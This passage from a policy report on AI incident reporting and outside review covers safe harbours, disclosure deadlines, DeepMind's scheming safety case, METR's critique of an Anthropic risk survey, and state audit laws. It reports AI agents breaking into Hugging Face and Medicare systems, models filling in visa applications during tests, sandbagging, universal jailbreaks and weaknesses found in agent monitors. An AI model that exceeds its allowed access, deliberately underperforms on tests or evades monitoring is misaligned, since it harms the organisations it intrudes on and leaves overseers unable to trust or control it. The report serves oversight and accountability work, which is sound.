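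It would help victims to know which company an agent came from. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and stopped it, but did not know that the agents were OpenAI's. Services Australia did not notice the agent on its systems, and would not have known which company to ask for help if it had. If developers attached a verifiable label to their agents' web traffic, a victim could contact the developer at once, without waiting for the developer to search its records. The label would work best for agents that stray by accident. If an agent uses stolen credentials or routes its traffic through another machine, the traffic may not carry the label.

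### Protection for early reporters

A report can become evidence against the developer, as OpenAI's report did in California's lawsuit. In the United States, the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects individuals, not companies, so lawmakers could require the reports anyway. But lawmakers would still depend on the developer to look for incidents and describe them frankly.

GovAI proposes piloting a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from certain legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also recommends protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. As a financial incentive, it proposes that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

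Whether a safe harbour protects honest reporting or misconduct would depend on its terms. A narrow one could reduce the fine, or stop the state from using the report as evidence, while still letting the state prove the facts from logs and witnesses. California could then still sue over the Hugging Face attack, and Hugging Face could still claim damages. If the protection covered the whole incident, a developer could run a reckless test and escape the consequences by reporting it promptly. GovAI's proposal for a pilot is sensible because nobody knows how many more incidents developers would report under either version.

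American aviation has had a similar bargain for decades. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, as TinyFish describes it, reports go to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying and can impose fines. NASA removes the reporter's identity, and the regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders get no protection. If AI developers had ten days from discovery, Anthropic's notices about Irregular and Philadelphia would have been on time, and OpenAI's about Medicare would have been at least 19 days late. An AI scheme could easily copy the separate recipient and the time limit, but anonymity would be harder because there are so few leading AI developers. A report about 1,200 agents on a shared message board would identify OpenAI without naming it. Anonymity might be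 more useful to individual engineers who want to report something their employer has not. An AI scheme that also excluded accidents would not protect reports of actual break-ins, so it would mainly encourage reports of near misses.

### Secrecy

An incident report may describe a flaw that attackers could use, so there is good reason to keep it confidential at first. Services Australia took the Medicare website offline on September 15, but was still repairing the code and checking its logs three days later. Its security chief planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent. The emails also show ministerial staff were worried about the news coverage. The public heard on September 24, nine days after the website went offline, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of that delay helped security.

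SB 53 keeps the reports confidential for much longer, since the public and other developers will see only anonymised summaries. With more detail, those developers could check their own systems for the same fault. Lahav's handling of the Irregular incidents has a similar drawback. He published an 11,000-word article in August but did not explain what had gone wrong technically, so a rival contractor cannot use it to check its own tests for the same fault.

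A rule could set a different deadline for each audience. The developer would tell the victim immediately and the authority within days. Other developers would get the technical cause as soon as the victim was safe, and the public would get an account by a fixed date unless the authority gave a reason for delay. OpenAI has set itself a similar deadline for informing the public. It promised in September to publish incidents within six business days when they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 when they needed a minor investigation, according to press reports that an Australian official quoted in an email. Such a deadline doesn't prevent long delays if the company itself decides when an incident is ready.

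### Checking the repairs

GovAI's last recommendation is to require a plan for fixing each failure and check that the developer carries it out. SB 53 requires neither. The EU AI Act calls for a report to include "possible corrective measures", and a Commission spokesman said companies have to be precise about them.

OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within two days of its July repair, so a plan alone is not enough. An authority that relied only on the company's first account would have missed the most important part, as with Cruise's crash reports.

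Anthropic's fixes were too narrow in a different way, if the later dates for the visa applications are correct. After the Irregular incidents, it stopped its cybersecurity tests and later cut off live internet access for some high-risk evaluations. The models that filled in visa applications were working on other tasks, so these measures did not stop them. A reviewer in August could have asked which other tests gave Claude internet access and whether anyone was monitoring them.

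In October, Anthropic extended the ban on live internet access to all its internal evaluations. The ban will last until the company confirms that its safeguards and monitoring reliably detect this kind of behaviour. Anthropic has not published the detection rate it would count as reliable, and under current American law it can decide on its own when it has reached that rate.

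## Independent review of safeguards and of failures

An outside reviewer could check whether Anthropic's monitoring is good enough to give its test models internet access again. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits, and several companies promised to give outside reviewers access. The value of a review depends on which question the reviewer answers and how much control the developer keeps over the answer.

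### Four jobs

| Job | Access the reviewer needs | What the result can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a safeguard before release | The model with its safeguards on and off, and plenty of time | How much work skilled attackers needed to get past it | That no easier attack exists, or that the safeguard will hold after the next update |
| Checking a safety case | The whole argument, the evidence behind it, and a description of the system and its users | Faulty reasoning, undefined terms, and claims that go beyond the evidence | That the developer ran its tests properly, unless the reviewer repeats them |
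| Auditing compliance with a safety framework | Internal records, release decisions and staff | Whether the developer did what it had promised | That the promises were strict enough |
| Investigating a failure | Complete and unaltered logs, the model involved, its training history and staff | What happened, and often why | How common such failures are, or that the repairs will prevent the next one |

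The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why testing safeguards and auditing compliance can't replace each other. The universal jailbreak that the British AI Security Institute built is irrelevant to whether OpenAI broke its own framework. That depended partly on how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model, which an auditor could have established from internal records. But the jailbreak would still have worked even if the auditor had found full compliance.

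Testing and investigating also differ in how much a developer has to reveal. A tester can do a lot with ordinary customer access, as long as the developer doesn't ban the account for making dangerous requests. An investigator needs records that the developer may never have shown anyone. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research depended on OpenAI for those records.

### Government tests of safeguards

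In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though finding them had become much harder. For requests about biological weapons, its experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. More capable models were not reliably better protected, and the institute found that protection varied widely between developers and between kinds of harm.

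These results support developers' claims that safeguards make attacks slow, but refute any claim that nobody can get past them. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and seven hours is one day's work for an expert, who can then pass the jailbreak on to people with no expertise. The ten hours the institute needed for GPT-5.3-Codex are not directly comparable, because that test concerned hacking.

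### A safety case from Google DeepMind

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its models, was not able to cause severe harm in this way. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how its developer monitors it.
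2. Tests show that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

The safety case's conclusion follows if both its premises are true. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in both, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Most of them worked through Arcadia Impact, which runs a taskforce on AI governance. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

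Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then went through the argument step by step, looking for "defeaters", or reasons a step might fail. They also worked out for themselves how Gemini could cause harm inside Google, and wrote three "counter-cases", or arguments that the safety case did not justify deployment.

#### Does severe harm require great stealth?

DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal analysis supporting this argument, and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to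 the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got through the normal controls without anyone hiding it.

Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion, the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike crash meets it. Both events were also accidents. To cause such a crash deliberately, a model would still need some stealth to get its change past the people and programs that check for errors. But it might have to deceive them only once, and the sabotage could look like an ordinary mistake. The examples therefore cast doubt on DeepMind's first premise but don't refute it.

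#### What the tests established

For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely DeepMind's test results would be if its claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities they tested in real use. The support was weak partly because a model may "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test, and partly because DeepMind had not specified which tools and how much memory the deployed model would have.

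Several gaps concerned the scope of the case. DeepMind did not define severe harm. It wrote that the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search. The case also relied on models lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind is trying to improve because they make a model more useful, yet it had no expiry condition.

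#### How much the criticism proves

Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or had written it as research. If it was research, some of the missing documents are less of a failing. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a recognised way to counter the bias of a safety case's authors but makes a critical result more likely. One of their criticisms was that DeepMind had not proved the absence of sandbagging, which probably no developer could do at present.

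The reviewers showed that DeepMind's published argument was too weak to justify deploying Gemini across Google, but they did not show that Gemini was dangerous. They also praised DeepMind for making its argument unusually explicit, which gave them more to criticise than a vaguer document would have.

Their counter-cases resemble an older idea, the "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which were invented to replace safety cases. The reviewers used their counter-cases more modestly, to test a safety case.

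They recommend that developers give reviewers a description of the system and its setting, an analysis of the hazards, and an estimate of the developers' confidence in each part of the argument. If a developer has to keep some evidence secret, it should say that the evidence exists, explain its role, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Reviewers should analyze the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that it does not limit which risks they consider.

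With closer contact, the team could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents, instead of spending part of their time reconstructing them. Even so, three months is long by the industry's standards. A three-month review that began when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 would have ended a week after Fable 5.1 came out.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

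METR had much more access when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that part, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its concern was that AI could speed up research, including research on AI, faster than anyone could control.

Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy for the results to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

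METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the private material METR received, including the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of Anthropic's research. METR also had five passages that were missing from another published report, and answers to more than two dozen questions, both from an earlier review.

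The lowest probability an employee could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at 1%. A 45% chance is far too high to support a claim of very low risk.

Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and afterwards counted none of them as believing that the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the worrying answers can shift the result in only one direction. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted this person as a no.

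METR also objected to the survey's framing, because the survey's opening told employees that the company would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Its more basic objection to the argument was that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it, for instance if models ran every experiment while people only chose the direction.

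METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. METR (2026) based this on its own tests and on the lack of public reports, months after release, of Opus 4.6 automating any important field. Anthropic did not have those months of experience when it released the model. It had privately shown METR further evidence, which METR found useful but insufficient. Anthropic's claim was probably true, but unless the company had more evidence than it showed METR, the claim was still an overstatement because it went beyond that evidence. If the claim was true, no later failure would have exposed the overstatement, so only someone who examined the evidence could have found it.

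#### What Anthropic changed

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. On May 8, it published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one of the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one employee had never directly answered and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These changes would make the report more accurate, but they would not address METR's main criticisms, which concerned the design of the survey and the argument built on it. Anthropic would need a new survey or other evidence to address those criticisms.

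METR (2026) had used the same arrangement in March for a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, with one review of the original and another of an expected revision. Having both helps readers, because a review of only the corrected text would not show what the reviewer had caught.

Anthropic could demand redactions, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had demanded them. Anthropic could also veto the review. It did neither, and it had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

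### Who controls the reviewer

A reviewer's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who gives it access and who can stop it from publishing. Review arrangements in 2026 differ on all four points.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who gives access | Who can hold back the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review for Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Anthropic | Anthropic, by redaction or veto |
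| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, within limits on competence and conflicts of interest | The developer | The developer, which the law requires to provide what the auditor reasonably needs | The developer may redact the report but must publish it |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants a review | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | Set by contract | Set by contract |
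| California's AB 1405 | The client, from a state register | The client | Set by contract | The auditor must give its report to the client |
| White House accord | Probably the company | Probably the company | The company, with no legal duty | The company, with no legal duty to publish |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, by invitation | Set by agreement | The company | Set by agreement |

An experiment on pollution shows why the first two columns matter. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Esther Duflo and other economists assigned some factories a randomly chosen auditor, paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited then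 cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the choice of auditor alone.

None of the laws or promises in the table assigns auditors at random or pays them from a central fund. Illinois's emergency-management agency is already allowed to charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the state's law. The state could collect the auditors' pay in the same way, if legislators allowed it.

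#### Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6. The law covers the same large developers as California's SB 53. From January 1, 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, including by following its own safety framework. The auditor must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the emergency-management agency and the attorney general. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

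Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the Act has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Carahsoft, a software reseller, lists a ban on any financial interest in the developer. That would rule out an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but an auditor who depends on an annual fee from the developer has much the same reason to please it.

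The strongest provision gives the auditor access to the developer's materials. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions. In the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, the Midas Project could not see whether OpenAI had privately assigned the missing risk tiers, but an auditor with this access could have checked. The auditor would still have had to decide whether OpenAI's framework required it to publish the tiers, and the word "substantially" allows a lenient answer.

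Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as examining risks and mitigations, which sounds broader than the compliance check described in the other summaries. If the audits only check compliance, a developer that made few commitments and kept them would pass.

#### California's two laws

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law does not require developers to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A designated organisation may charge market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. It must stay free of the client's control, and the agency's rules for suspending it must account for conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

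Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but need not report what it found at any developer. A developer's main legal reason to take part is that a court hearing a claim of harm must treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive. Senator Jerry McNerney's office says the law he wrote takes effect on January 1, but the agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria.

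AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register of auditors, due by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" AI audit. People can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state can remove the auditor from the register. If "covered" means the same as in SB 813, it includes only checks of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law, so METR's review of the survey would not be a covered audit.

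An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier draft also banned auditors from working for the client for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped this ban. An auditor hoping for a well-paid job at an AI company could therefore write a favorable report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

### What has begun

None of the audits under these state laws had begun by the autumn of 2026. The White House accord, too, consists mostly of promises. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on September 29. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary. Nobody could enforce it in court if a company hired a weak auditor or ignored a strong one.

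Earlier that month, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, and Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could see a warning like OpenAI's June 27 alert before an attack followed, whereas an annual auditor would read about it months later. But a reviewer who works beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and the company can withdraw its invitation.

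METR has come closest to this so far. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI and had also found new vulnerabilities. The findings show that skilled people can find weaknesses in such a monitor within three weeks. They don't contradict OpenAI's claim that its monitor would have caught the July attack, because the July agents made little effort to hide. The Anthropic exercise took place before the September promises, and neither exercise created a permanent post.

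METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, and reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Before those reviews came out, Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could request an outside review of the August report but had not. A review ordered by the Trust would be more independent of the managers who wrote the report.

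METR wrote its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) under an agreement that gave the participating companies no right to approve the text. METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements, but added that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Researchers without an invitation

Many people who find flaws in safeguards have no agreement with the developer. In the United States, the main law against hacking forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and testing a safeguard can look like unauthorised access. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It was also written for security flaws, so it may not cover a researcher who tests whether a chatbot encourages suicidal users.

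A more common risk for testers is losing their accounts. Developers' terms of use typically forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a tester's requests look much like an attacker's. In 2024, more than 100 researchers asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. That October, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on AI trustworthiness, partly because the researchers' main obstacles came from the companies' terms rather than copyright law.

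Outside testers cannot legally run some tests, even with the developer's permission. Reporters could check whether Grok would undress consenting adults in images, but American law makes it a crime to produce sexual images of children for any purpose. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can produce such images. Without such a rule, the public has to trust the developer's account of its safeguards or wait until children have been harmed to learn that they failed.

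Researchers can report flaws through bug bounties such as the one Anthropic runs on HackerOne. The developer writes the rules, judges the reports and often forbids publication without its consent. If it decides that a finding is minor or not a real jailbreak, as Anthropic did with one hacker's claim about Fable 5, the researcher can publish, which may help attackers, or drop the matter, which leaves the developer's judgement unchecked. Amazon had a third option because its chief executive could speak to the Treasury secretary.

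Ordinary software security partly addresses this problem with publication deadlines. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. The CERT Coordination Center, a neutral body at Carnegie Mellon University, takes reports from researchers whom companies ignore and normally publishes the flaws after 45 days. Deadlines work less well for jailbreaks, because a repair may block only one version of a technique and the same technique may work on other companies' models.

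The AI Security Institute and CAISI have the expertise to settle a dispute over a jailbreak by repeating the attack themselves. The researcher who reported the jailbreak would need some assurance that the two bodies would publish the result. The public learned of CAISI's verdict on Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic.

### The case against audits

Business groups argue that laws on AI audits have come before there is a profession to carry them out. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, says that no credible system of independent audits exists yet (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" for lack of objective standards and warned that a register would encourage audits of questionable quality, according to Citizen Portal. These groups represent companies that would have to pay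 for audits, but experienced reviewers are in short supply. Within a year, a single organization, METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack, tested monitoring at two companies, evaluated new models and reviewed several risk reports. Some of the people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case had never worked on one before.

Waiting may not solve the shortage of AI auditors, because few people will train for the job if nobody is required to hire them. Illinois has given developers and auditors about 18 months to prepare. Funding is growing faster than the supply of experienced staff: in August, METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Supporters of AB 1405 compared AI audits with financial audits, which also needed laws before they became routine. But financial auditors check accounts against detailed outside rules, while an AI auditor in Illinois will have only the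 developer's own framework.

Reviewers also create security risks. Someone who knows how to get past a leading model's monitoring is an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Irregular, an outside contractor, helped cause the kind of incident its tests were meant to prevent. Developers can reduce the danger by having reviewers work on company premises, as METR did at OpenAI, but this gives the developer even more control over what they see.

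The most serious objection is that a favourable audit may reassure people more than it should. Suppose 80% of developers comply with their frameworks and always pass, and a careful auditor catches 60% of the rest. A developer that passes then has about a 91% chance of being compliant, up from 80%. With a lenient auditor who catches only 20%, the chance is 83%. Customers would see "passed" in both cases, and many would take it as proof that the product is safe, though neither auditor had examined whether it was.

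Safety cases raise a similar worry. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who argues that writing them has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue for safety may stop looking for reasons to doubt it, and a reviewer who sees only the finished argument may never learn what the team left out.

METR's review of the survey judged the evidence, the reasoning and the conclusion separately instead of giving a single pass or fail, so readers could see that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but not that Anthropic had proved it. Illinois's auditors will have to list every deviation they find, which could be just as informative if developers don't redact the list.
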